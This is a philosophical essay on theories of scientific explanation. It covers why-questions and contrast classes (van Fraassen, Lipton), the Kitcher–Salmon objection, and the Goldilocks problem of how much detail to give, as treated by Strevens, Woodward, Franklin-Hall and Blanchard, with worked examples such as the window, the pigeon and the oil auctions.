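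Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next tick. The rule and the starting grid together determine everything that will happen, so anyone who has them has a complete account. Yet some starting grids behave as computers, and Dennett imagines a vast one that plays chess. An observer who knows this can make a fair guess at what the grid will do next by thinking of a good move in the current chess position. Someone who knows only the rule and the state of the grid has to update an enormous number of cells, and even after doing so correctly would not know that a bishop had moved.

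Dennett accepts that the guess about the bishop is riskier than the calculation, but people tolerate occasional mistakes because guessing saves so much effort. His Martians don't need to save effort. They could find the chess game or the share order if they looked for short descriptions, so they fail for a different reason than the reader with a million rows and one afternoon. They have never asked a question to which "he bought 500 shares" is the answer. Under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, the Martians already know that he bought the shares, because it follows from what they know. Dennett describes them as not knowing it, and it is hard to see how a longer account of the particles could change that.

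## How a question selects among causes

Dennett's Martians could predict every movement of the stockbroker's fingers, but they never asked why he made them. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, considers an imaginary being that knows everything. He rejects the view that such a being would have the complete explanation of every event, while humans grasp only parts of it because they are limited. In his view, a being with no particular interests, which never thought of Caesar's death as an assassination or as a multiple stabbing, would have no why-questions, and so no explanations in the ordinary sense. If it did have interests, its questions would depend on context as much as anyone else's, and its only advantage would be that it always had the information to answer them.

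On this theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and the question determines which of an event's many causes belong in the answer.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean several things. It may ask why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it when he could have handed it back. "He was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was handing the apple back, but a poor one if the alternative was a pear. Van Fraassen credits this observation to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson from 1974. He represents a why-question as an ordered triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

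- P is the *topic*, the fact that the question is about (Adam ate the apple).
- X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic (Adam ate the apple, the pear or the pomegranate).
- R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

The relevance relation matters even when the topic and the alternatives stay the same. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "The switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb" would normally be a cheeky reply, because the father wants an answer like "We're expecting company." But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, the remark about the switch is the answer he needs.

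A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A stands in relation R to P and X. Sometimes the right response is to reject the question. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?", which doesn't arise for someone who knows only that Hoffa disappeared.

Changing the contrast class can leave a question without an answer. If a mother asks why her eldest son, out of all her sons, has paresis, a doctor can tell her that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, nobody can say why he, out of all the members, developed paresis.

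Van Fraassen grades an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In his example there are 1,000 possibilities. Before the answer, the topic and nine alternatives have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After it, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each alternative about 0.0009. The topic is slightly less likely than before, but it is now about 99 times as likely as any alternative, when previously nine were just as likely. Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the three criteria, and he says he has less confidence in this part of the theory than in the rest.

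### Looking for a difference

These grades help people judge an answer once they have one, and Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a rule for finding it. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another, which Lipton calls the *foil*, should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the case where the foil didn't happen.

Suppose there is a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, when it rained. The lack of reserves explains why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought but had stored food. Both people can be right, because they have different foils in mind.

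Lewis had proposed a different rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative happened. Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His wish to be among friends does not, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited him, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would have been a cause of his going to Monash but not of his going to Oxford. Yet it would not explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because Oxford's invitation would be its counterpart.

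The equations for the house fire show how the foil selects a cause. Let the house that burned down be number 12, and suppose that two neighbouring houses work in the same way:

| House | Cord frayed | Power on | Curtain touches cord | Battery in alarm | House destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 14 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 16 | yes | yes | no | no | no |

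House number 12 burned down rather than number 14 because its alarm had no battery. It burned down rather than number 16 because its curtain touched a frayed cord. The frayed cord was also a cause of the fire, but it explains neither contrast, since all three houses had a frayed cord.

Someone who asks only why number 12 burned down is asking, in effect, what would have been different if it hadn't. That question has too many answers. Lipton points out that a foil holds constant everything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner has never noticed. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full law-based explanation. This "may not be much help", he says, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's running normally, and if he removed one of them the engine might stop. He is much more likely to learn what to repair from an explanation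 of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

A reader of a complete account can therefore use a foil to search it, by comparing two histories and keeping the differences. The reader must still pick out the relevant ones, because two houses differ in thousands of ways and most of these, such as their tenants' birthdays, have nothing to do with fire. More than one difference may also matter. A house with a battery in its alarm and a curtain well away from the cord would differ from number 12 in two ways, either of which would have saved number 12. Lipton leaves open how to treat such cases. He also gives no general definition of a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

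Sometimes there is no second case to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer, and its mercury only rose. With a causal model, we can set the temperature to a lower value, calculate what the mercury would have done, and use the result as the missing case. Lipton suggests adding something like this to his rule but doesn't develop it.

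### Can anything explain anything?

Lipton requires the answer to be a cause. Van Fraassen's definition of a why-question does not, and Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argued in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that without this requirement his theory lets almost anything explain almost anything.

Salmon restated the argument two years later in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. Formally, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so a relation R can consist of a single pair that links any true statement to a question about any fact. Suppose R links only the statement that Lisbon lies west of Madrid to the question of why the house burned down. "Because Lisbon lies west of Madrid" then meets every condition for a direct answer.

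He and Kitcher also describe an astrologer who explains why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on another day that year or not at all that year, by citing the positions of the planets at his birth. Salmon thinks this answer scores highest on all of van Fraassen's criteria, because the positions are well known and the astrologer can derive the date from them. This seems too generous, because van Fraassen judges how strongly an answer favours the topic by the general theories that people accept in the context, and according to modern physics the planets at Kennedy's birth made no date more likely than any other. The astrologer's answer scores highest only if astrology counts as accepted theory. The example about Lisbon avoids this problem, at least as a case of a direct answer. Kitcher and Salmon also say they have a formal proof that any true statement can be an indispensable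 part of a top-scoring explanation.

An obvious repair is to require that R be a genuine relevance relation, but Salmon finds it hard to say what makes one genuine. Logical deduction isn't enough. If Horace is on the Greenbury School Board and all its members are bald, it follows that Horace is bald, but his membership doesn't explain his baldness. Deduction from laws of nature isn't enough either. Anyone who knows the length of a flagpole's shadow and the height of the sun can deduce the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain it. Van Fraassen replies to cases of this kind with a story about a man who chose the height of his tower so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace. Salmon answers that the man's wish, which came before the shadow, explains the height.

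Philosophers disagree about whether van Fraassen left the relevance relation R unlimited. He writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, read this as an explicit limit on R. In their view, Kitcher and Salmon mistakenly graded answers to a question that van Fraassen would have rejected. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands what context does in the theory. But van Fraassen's wording partly excuses his critics. When he discusses why an electrical conductor warped, he says that the relevance relation might admit even witches' spells, because the weighing of answers comes later.

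Kitcher and Salmon also argue that the limit would conflict with van Fraassen's empiricism. He holds that a good theory has no objective merit beyond fitting what people can observe. But if some relations are objectively explanatory and others aren't, theories that identify the explanatory ones seem to have a further merit.

Salmon suggested that Railton's ideal text, the complete account of an event, should limit what can count as an answer, and that context should only select from it. This gives the complete account a use even if nobody reads all of it. An astrological explanation of Kennedy's death fails because the true account contains no influence of the planets. Many useless answers would still pass. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton imagines students who blame their late essays on the Big Bang. The Big Bang is a real cause of the lateness, so only the teacher's question rules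 it out as an answer.

Lloyd and Anderson accept that this works but still hold that an ideal text makes no difference in practice. In their example, Bill asks why one person in a study developed lung cancer when the others did not, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane replies that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking is irrelevant. He has no grounds for rejecting the question if his only authority is a tarot reader, but he may reject it if he justifiably holds a rival scientific theory. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that the remaining dispute is about what objectivity means, and that a theory of explanation can't settle it.

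They are probably right about how people decide which answers to accept. But the two accounts differ about cases where a justified theory turns out to be false. If Dick had good reasons for his theory, he was entitled to reject Bill's question. Later scientists will still want to say that smoking explained the cancer all along, whatever Dick's community believed. This is easy to say with an ideal text, while an empiricist can say it only relative to the theory that scientists accept now.

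### Two biologists and the vampire bats

On the ontic view, people choose which fact to ask about and perhaps what to contrast it with, and the world determines the rest. In *Eight Other Questions about Explanation*, Potochnik uses this to distinguish the ontic view from the *communicative* approach she prefers, on which the audience influences what explains what beyond choosing the question. Her example in *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First* is about vampire bats.

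When vampire bats gather after a night's hunting, those that have fed regurgitate some blood for those that haven't. Someone who asks why bats share food needs to hear about the evolution of cooperation, while someone who asks why they regurgitate blood needs to hear about their anatomy. The explanation also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. To explain why bats share selectively rather than not at all, a biologist has to say what favoured cooperation over competition. To explain why they share selectively rather than with everyone, the biologist might describe how grooming helps them choose partners.

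Potochnik then keeps both the fact and the contrast fixed, asking why the bats share selectively rather than not at all. One biologist wants to know what advantage sharing brings. Gerald Wilkinson's answer, published in 1984, was reciprocal altruism. Bats that fail to feed run such a high risk of starving that a bat benefits from sharing, because others will share with it in turn. Another biologist wants to know how the trait is inherited. Potochnik doesn't know the answer, but she sketches two possibilities: sharers may carry different genes, or young bats may learn to share from the adults that raise them. Each biologist needs only the barest outline of the other's explanation. The first can say just that sharing is somehow heritable, and the second can sum up the advantage in a single number.

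A defender of the view that contrast is enough could reply that the biologists are really asking two finer-grained questions. A simplified model makes the reply precise. Let s be the advantage that sharers have over non-sharers in leaving offspring, and let h say how closely offspring take after their parents in this respect, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let g be the rise in sharing per generation, with

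g = h × s.

If s is 0.10 and h is 0.5, then g is 0.05. One biologist could ask why s is positive rather than zero, and the other could ask the same about h. These questions have different topics and different contrasts.

Potochnik denies that the topics differ. She says both biologists want to know why bats share, but they are interested in different factors on which sharing depends. In the model, both ask about g, and each wants to hear about a different input. It seems to make little difference whether we describe this as two questions about the inputs or as one question about g with a note saying which input to discuss. Van Fraassen's relevance relation would serve as the note. Either way, we can't tell from the sentence "Why do bats share selectively rather than not at all?" which explanation the speaker wants, so whoever answers has to find out.

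Potochnik also makes the stronger claim that an explanation combining both accounts would be worse for both biologists, and not only because it would be longer. She thinks that if the biologist who asked about the advantage of sharing also heard the details of genes or learning, the explanation would wrongly indicate that the advantage depends on how bats inherit the trait. She extends Strevens's principle that an explanation should cite only what makes a difference to what is being explained. If the audience's interests single out one dependence, she argues, the explanation should cite only what makes a difference to that dependence.

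In the model, the combined explanation can be entirely accurate. If we set h to 0, sharing stops spreading, but the advantage s is still 0.10. So the spread depends on inheritance but the advantage doesn't, and a combined explanation can include both facts. Potochnik herself says that food-sharing depends on the details of inheritance, although the ecological sources of fitness do not.

Potochnik recognises that Lewis would locate the fault in the conversation. People expect a speaker to mention only what bears on their question, so a biologist who asked about the advantage and heard about genes might well infer that the genes affect it. A common test of whether a remark only suggests something is whether the speaker can deny it without contradiction. The speaker here could add that how bats inherit the trait makes no difference to the advantage, and this would be consistent with everything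 else in the combined explanation, which favours Lewis. Potochnik could answer that someone who offers an explanation, unlike someone who lists facts, claims that everything in it matters to the point at issue. She says a full defence of her claim will have to wait.

Potochnik predicts that separate explanations of the same phenomenon will persist and even multiply, and that scientists will combine them only when someone wants to know how the factors interact. She thinks scientific practice supports this prediction. Lewis could predict the same, because specialists have little reason to give each other information that nobody has asked for.

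### Four explanations of a car crash

Van Fraassen quotes a passage in which the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagines four people explaining a death on the road. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakeblock, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen lists four proposals from other philosophers for identifying "the" cause in such cases: it is the factor people can best control, it is often the one they can't control, it is the one they didn't know about, or it is the one that varies most. He thinks the proposals differ so much because the choice depends on who is asking.

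He adds that in a certain sense the answers can't be combined, because nobody can vary a thing and hold it fixed at the same time. The planner holds the car's condition fixed and considers what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and considers what would have happened with better brakes. On van Fraassen's theory, each expert may be using a different relevance relation.

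But the experts may instead be describing different parts of one causal model. Let n, b and v be 1 if the driver is negligent, the brake is defective and shrubbery blocks the view, and suppose that the crash needs all three. Let x stand for the crash, m for the haemorrhage and d for the death:

- x = n × b × v
- m = x
- d = m

On the day of the crash, every variable was 1. Cutting the shrubbery sets v to 0, and d becomes 0. d also becomes 0 if someone repairs the brake or the driver takes care. If a surgeon stops the bleeding in time, m and d become 0 although the crash still happens. All four experts are therefore right, and their claims follow from the same three equations. Van Fraassen is right that no single intervention can both vary the brakes and hold them fixed, but the planner and the carriage-builder consider different interventions, so their results don't contradict each other.

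For this crash, a single model is the simpler reading. It needs only one explanatory relation, dependence under intervention, and the experts differ over which variable to discuss. Their choices also fit what each of them can do something about. The planner can have shrubbery cut back and the physician can treat bleeding. (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard build a formal account of explanation on decisions like these.)

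The driver's decision to leave home at eight o'clock may have been just as necessary for the crash as his carelessness, but no court would call it negligent. The equations don't distinguish between these two causes, so the barrister's answer must also include a legal standard of care. This standard selects among causes the model can already contain and doesn't require a new kind of explanation.

Functions look harder to fit into a causal model. Van Fraassen notes that people explain why blood circulates by saying that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. The supply of oxygen is an effect of the circulation, not a cause. Lipton thinks the second kind of explanation is still indirectly causal. Saying that a polar bear's white fur is for camouflage means that white fur gave its ancestors an advantage and so led to white-furred bears today. A causal model that went back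 far enough could include this history.

One of Lipton's other examples does need a relation other than causation. Someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air so that they spin and tumble, and a photograph shows many more of them near the horizontal than near the vertical. This is because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only two, up and down. If every direction in space is equally likely, half the sticks will lie within 30 degrees of the horizontal and only about 13 per cent within 30 degrees of the vertical. This explains the photograph, but it is a fact of geometry that nobody can intervene on. Someone who asks about the pattern wants this geometry, while someone who asks about the throw wants a cause.

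Even when people agree on which cause to cite, they can describe it in a useless way. Suppose decayed insulation caused a fire, and page 17 of the accident report mentions the decay. "The event reported on page 17" refers to the right cause, but Lipton points out that it explains nothing to someone who asks why the fire started. He suggests that a good description picks out a feature that made a difference. The fire would not have started if the insulation had been sound, but it would have started whatever was written on page 17.

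## How much detail about the selected causes

After using a question to select the causes, whoever answers it still has to decide how finely to describe them. In Lipton's accident report, decayed insulation started the fire. An investigator could write that the insulation was in poor condition, that it had a crack four centimetres long, or that its molecules were in particular positions.

### The peg and the pigeon

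The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in 1975. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and deduce from this list and the laws of physics that the peg won't go through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one.

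Geometry is enough to explain why the peg doesn't fit through the round hole. A square with sides of length s has a diagonal of s√2, so it fits a round one-inch hole only if s is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71 inches. The peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the hole. Any rigid cube, wood or steel, with sides between 0.71 and 1 inch would go through the square hole but not the round one, and a list of particles doesn't make this obvious.

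Stephen Yablo's example, from 1992, is about a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Its trainer shows it a scarlet card and it pecks. "Because the card was scarlet" is true, but "because the card was red" seems a better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. "Because the card was coloured" is too general, since blue cards are also coloured. Yablo's requirement of *proportionality* is that a cited cause should be neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires. (A philosopher who thinks more information always explains better can diagnose both examples differently, as cases where the detailed description merely omits the fact that other shades or sizes would have done as well.)

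This requirement is hard to turn into a rule. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, imagines that Sam is vomiting because he ate a carton of raw eggs. It is also true that he ate raw eggs bought on a midday shopping trip, and that he either ate raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka. Adding the shopping trip makes the explanation too strong, and adding the vodka as an alternative makes it too weak. Weatherson calls the task of saying why "eggs" alone is just right the *Goldilocks problem*. One possible rule is to prefer the weaker of two explanations whenever the event would still have happened if only the weaker one were true. This rule excludes the shopping trip, but it also favours "eggs or vodka" over "eggs", because the vodka alone would have made Sam sick.

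### Strevens's procedure

Strevens's *kairetic* theory (from the Greek *kairos*, a crucial moment) gives a procedure for removing detail. As Weatherson summarises it, an explanation of an event is a valid argument with true premises and the event as its conclusion. The argument must also follow the actual causes, so if it goes from C to E, C must have caused E. Strevens says such premises *causally entail* the event. The length of a flagpole's shadow, for example, doesn't causally entail the pole's height.

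Suppose a window breaks whenever something hits it with a momentum (mass times speed) above 20 kg m/s. A red ball with a mass of 5 kg hits it at 10 m/s, so the momentum is 50 kg m/s. A detailed causal model might have these premises:

- A red ball hit the window at noon.
- Its mass was 5 kg and its speed was 10 m/s.
- Anything that hits this window with a momentum above 20 kg m/s breaks it, unless something interferes.
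- Nothing interfered.

The procedure removes or loosens every detail that the conclusion can do without.

1. Delete the colour and the time of day. The premises still entail that the window broke, so both go.
2. Delete the speed. The premises no longer entail the breaking, because a 5 kg ball at 3 m/s has a momentum of only 15. Something about the speed has to stay.
3. Loosen the speed instead. For a 5 kg ball, any speed above 4 m/s is enough, so "10 m/s" becomes "above 4 m/s".
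4. Loosen the mass. A lighter ball at just over 4 m/s might not break the window, so "5 kg" can only become "at least 5 kg".

Loosening the mass before the speed would have given "more than 2 kg, at 10 m/s or faster". Neither result implies the other, so loosening one detail at a time can stop too early. Both imply that the momentum was above 20 kg m/s, which is the weakest condition on mass and speed that still entails the breaking. A 1 kg ball at 25 m/s meets this condition but fits neither of the other descriptions. The best model therefore replaces the exact mass and speed with "momentum above 20 kg m/s". On this theory, the ball's momentum made a difference to the window because it was above 20 kg m/s, and its exact value of 50 was irrelevant.

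Strevens's test removes a premise from an argument, whereas asking what would have happened without the ball removes an event from the world. Suppose a second ball was close behind and would have broken the window if the first had missed. The window would have broken without the first ball, although the first ball broke it. But an argument that starts from the first ball's flight no longer reaches its conclusion without that flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that the second ball slightly affects exactly how the glass shatters, so a complete physical model includes it. The procedure might then keep the second ball and discard the first, and Strevens needs a further requirement to rule this out.

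The procedure also suggests how a model can explain something despite assumptions that everyone knows are false. For example, the ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, interprets this as a claim that those forces make no difference to whether a gas approximately follows Boyle's law (pressure and volume are inversely proportional at a fixed temperature). Similarly, a physicist explaining why the window broke can ignore air resistance if the window would have broken with or without it. If air resistance took 2 per cent off the ball's speed, the momentum was still 49, which was enough to break the window. But if the ball had started with a momentum of 20.2, the same percentage loss would have left it with too little momentum to break the window, and ignoring air resistance would have been a mistake.

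### Cohesion

"Something hit the window with a momentum above 20, or a bomb exploded beside it" is weaker than the statement about momentum alone, but with a suitable law about bombs, it still entails that the window broke. If weaker premises are always better, the procedure should also add lorries and earthquakes as further alternatives.

Strevens therefore requires *cohesion*, which means that the possible causal processes that fit the premises must form a contiguous set. Roughly, we can get from any one of them to any other through a series of very small changes without leaving the set. Weatherson's example of a cohesive premise is that Suzy threw a brick at between 5 and 30 mph. Her hardest throw is very different from her softest, but a series of slightly different throws connects them. "Either Billy or Suzy threw a brick at exactly 2π mph" arguably isn't cohesive, because no permitted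 throws lie between Billy's and Suzy's, even if their throws are very similar. In the window example, all combinations of mass and speed with a product above 20 form one unbroken region, and the bomb is outside it.

It isn't clear that cohesion always stops the procedure in time. Contiguity here is a matter of fundamental physics, and many possible devices lie between a ball and a bomb. One might be a ball with a pinch of explosive inside, the next a ball with a little more explosive and a little less speed, and so on, each of which breaks the window. "Ball or bomb" has a gap because it leaves out these devices, but a weaker description that covers them all might not. Weatherson points out that the set of all possible causal processes is contiguous, despite its variety. If the set of all window-breaking processes is too, then cohesion permits the useless explanation that something happened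 that was enough to break the window.

Weatherson himself objects that cohesion excludes too much. His example comes from the economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter, who studied auctions of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that already held a neighbouring tract made large profits on average, while the others roughly broke even. Oil deposits can cross tract boundaries, so a neighbour has a good idea of what a tract contains, while an outsider has to guess.

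Their explanation starts from a simple game. A tract is worth x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The neighbour knows x, the outsider doesn't, and the higher bid wins. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the neighbour bids x/2 and the outsider picks a bid at random between 0 and ½. We can check both strategies:

- If the neighbour bids b, she wins with probability 2b and gains x − b when she does. Her expected gain of 2b(x − b) is greatest when b = x/2, and it is then x²/2.
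- If the outsider bids b, he wins only when x/2 is below b, so only when x is below 2b. The tracts he wins are worth b on average, which is what he pays for them, so he gains nothing.

The game also explains why outsiders keep bidding. If they stopped, neighbours could win every tract for a penny, so outsiders could profit by bidding again.

Weatherson lists several things that could cause real firms to play these strategies. The firms may be perfectly rational, or they may worry that their plans will leak. Perhaps firms with other strategies have gone out of business, or game theorists run the surviving firms. Probably several of these are true at once. These processes are physically very different and nothing connects them, so the economists' explanation isn't cohesive, and Strevens's theory implies that it isn't a good one.

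Strevens could reply that economists assume that firms reach equilibrium, and explain only what follows. Weatherson thinks this concedes too much, because economists also want to explain how firms get there and stay there. Strevens could also reply that an explanation can refer to a process without describing it, as when someone says that a thermostat keeps the room warm and means the one on the wall. But economists here are explaining an average over many firms, which may have reached equilibrium in different ways. Weatherson concludes that cohesion from the standpoint of economics is what matters, and that philosophers still have to say what this cohesion is.

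The Stanford Encyclopedia entry partly defends Strevens. It agrees that an explanation is incomplete if it relies on a generalisation that holds for very different underlying reasons and nobody has explained how it comes to hold in all those cases. That seems right about the auctions too. The game explains a good deal, but an account of why firms play it this way would explain more.

### Woodward on dependence

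James Woodward, the best-known defender of the *interventionist* account of explanation, has a different idea of what explanations are for. In his view, an explanation should show how the explanandum would have been different if someone had intervened on its causes. At a minimum, it has to state the actual value of some variable and correctly describe how the outcome depends on that variable, including at least one change that would have altered the outcome. For the window:

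- broken, if mass × speed is above 20 kg m/s
- intact, otherwise.

From this, we can work out that the window would still have broken at half the speed (a momentum of 25) but not at 3 m/s (a momentum of 15). Strevens's premises include a law about momenta above 20 but none about lower ones, so they alone don't entail that the window wouldn't have broken at 3 m/s.

Woodward's version of proportionality has two parts. An explanation should give accurate information about when the alternative outcomes would occur, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same outcome. Whether it meets this standard depends on the alternative it has in mind, as several explanations of the pigeon's pecking show:

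| Cause | Alternative | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet card | Card of any other colour | False, since the pigeon would also peck at crimson |
| Scarlet card | Cyan card | Leaves out all other colours |
| Red card | Card of any other colour | Leaves out other ways to make the pigeon peck |
| Red card, food, tickling or electrical stimulation of the brain | None of these | Leaves out which one happened |

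In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) uses comparisons like these to argue that Woodward's account fails. "Scarlet rather than cyan" meets his standard perfectly, because each of its two values goes with exactly one outcome. So the standard, as he worded it, can't show that "red" is better.

She suspects that defenders of proportionality also want an explanation to cover the full range of circumstances in which the outcome would or wouldn't occur. This standard favours red over scarlet, but it favours the long list in the last row even more. Similarly, an ecologist may explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, but a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake could also have caused one. By this standard, the ecologist should say only that at least one of these things happened.

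Franklin-Hall considers whether *stability* could stop this. A causal relationship is more stable if it holds under a wider range of background conditions. The pigeon pecks at red only if the light is on, and at food only if the air carries the smell, so the long list depends on more background conditions than "red" does. But she shows how to avoid this dependence by writing the conditions into the cause, as in "a red card with the light on, or food with air moving, or …". The resulting explanation meets every standard and is even less like one a scientist would give. She thinks the problem is that interventionists count anything that can take at least two values as a variable.

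### Does Blanchard's reply succeed?

Blanchard (2020) argues in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that interventionists have no reason to favour the long list, "red, tickling or food". Moving from scarlet to red only adds information. Anyone who knows that the pigeon pecks at red cards and no others can work out that it would not have pecked at cyan. But moving from red to the long list also loses information. Someone who knows only that one of the three caused the pecking can't tell whether changing the card would have prevented it, because somebody might have been tickling the pigeon. To be sure of preventing the pecking, they would have to change the card and make sure nobody tickled or fed the pigeon.

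The difference is that scarlet and crimson are *alternatives*, because a card can't be both all over. Colour and tickling are *distinct*, because someone can tickle a pigeon while showing it a red card. Blanchard holds that an explanation gets better by covering more alternatives to the cause it cites, but not by covering distinct causes. His principle of specificity adds that if a broad description combines a factor that someone could have changed to prevent the event with distinct factors that would have made no difference, it is better to cite the first factor alone. In his example, a window breaks when Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 m/s, although any speed above 3 m/s would have broken it. "Above 3 m/s" is a better explanation than either "3.8 m/s" or "above 3 m/s, or a bomb exploded".

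The reply works for the pigeon if we describe the situation with separate variables for colour, tickling and food. But suppose a machine delivers the stimuli, using a dial with five positions: red card, cyan card, tickling, food and nothing. The dial can be in only one position at a time, so tickling is now an alternative to the red card, just as crimson is an alternative to scarlet. Blanchard's rule about alternatives then favours "the dial was at red, tickling or food" over "the dial was at red rather than cyan". His principle of specificity doesn't reverse this, because turning the dial to "nothing" would have prevented the pecking whichever of the three positions it was in. Yet the favoured answer doesn't say which of the three stimuli the pigeon received.

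Blanchard's reply therefore assumes that we already have suitable variables, which Franklin-Hall said interventionists lack. Blanchard reports an answer from Woodward that may help. Woodward prefers separate variables because they show that we can block one causal route without affecting the rest. Even with the dial, if we blindfold the pigeon, the red card stops working but tickling doesn't. This is an experimental reason to keep colour and tickling separate. The separation may be a matter of degree, though, because a tinted lens could block scarlet light and let some other red through.

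Allowing a cause to have more than two values would also help. "The dial was at red, and the pigeon pecks when it is at red, tickling or food" states what happened and everything that would have changed it. According to Blanchard, Woodward later dropped the requirement that an explanation should not distinguish between causes with the same effect, because of an example in which a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be odd to insist that Y is 6 because X is "3 or 22" when X is 3. But without that requirement, "the card was scarlet, and the pigeon pecks at all reds and nothing else" is as good as the explanation that mentions only red. Interventionists can then avoid descriptions that are too abstract, but they have little reason left to think that removing detail makes an explanation better.

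### Physical detail and generality

Explanations can differ in how much detail they give about the steps between a cause and its effect, as well as in how they describe the cause. In Franklin-Hall's example, a driver explains why her car sped up by saying only that she pressed the pedal and that pressing it makes the car go faster, while a mechanic describes what each part of the engine did. Franklin-Hall argues that by Woodward's standard the mechanic's explanation is always better, because it answers every question the driver's does and also questions about what would happen if the link between pedal and speed broke down. If the same reasoning applies to the engine parts, an explanation that described their atoms would be better still. Blanchard's examples don't deal with this kind of detail.

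Deciding how much detail to give about the selected causes is the hardest part of the Goldilocks problem. People want an explanation to locate an event in the causal structure of the world, which favours physical detail. They also want it to show what the event has in common with others, which favours generality. In Strevens's terms, physical detail and generality make an explanation deeper in different senses. Weatherson notes that for Lewis the most detailed explanation is the best one, and people leave out details such as the shopping trip only for practical reasons.

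Strevens tries to satisfy both demands by starting with the physical processes and then removing whatever made no difference to the outcome. The resulting explanation can be very general, but physics determines what it may leave out. This approach works well for the window, but it works for the auctions only if economists treat part of the explanation as given.

Philosophers who explain phenomena by describing mechanisms also face this difficulty. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall compares several accurate models of how a nerve cell that receives chemical signals releases its own. The textbook model describes channels in the membrane that open and let sodium and later calcium into the cell. Another model divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. A third follows every atom. All three describe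 parts that interact causally, but only the textbook model seems to explain much. Defenders of mechanistic explanation say that a model should use the proper parts at the right level, but Franklin-Hall argues that they have not yet given a rule for identifying either.

*The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* proposes a trade-off between abstraction and stability. A good explanation cites causes that can be described abstractly but still do a lot to make the event stable. This approach at least recognises that the two demands compete, but applying it in a close case would require a way to measure abstraction and stability on a common scale.

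### What depends on the reader

Readers' interests play a part in these accounts when someone chooses what to explain. "Momentum above 20" explains why the window broke, but if someone asks why a piece of glass landed six metres away, Strevens's procedure will probably have to keep the momentum almost exact. Inquirers can also decide what to take as given, as economists might do with equilibrium. Context plays an even smaller part in Woodward's account. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, it only determines which alternatives to the explanandum the question is about.

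After that, the facts determine whether some premises entail the event, whether a set of processes is contiguous, and what would have happened under an intervention. It is harder to say whether the choice of variables depends on the reader. It doesn't if it follows from which causal routes people could block separately. But the philosopher John Campbell prefers variables that people can currently manipulate, which would favour psychological explanations of behaviour, since it is easier to talk to someone than to adjust their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the proper level of explanation would then change whenever someone invented a new tool, and that astrophysicists explain things that nobody can manipulate.

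How specific the wording should be also depends on what the listener knows. Blanchard argues that "a red stimulus" is not too vague, even though the stimulus could have been a tile or a shirt, because the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw. A stranger to the laboratory needs no more detail. But if two colleagues both know that the pigeon's room contains a red triangle and a red square, he thinks one should tell the other that the stimulus was the triangle.

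Strevens holds that a person understands why something happened only if they *grasp* a correct explanation of it, which takes more than knowing that the explanation is true. For example, someone might know Newton's laws, and have learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, without seeing how. Strevens says this person doesn't yet understand Kepler's laws.

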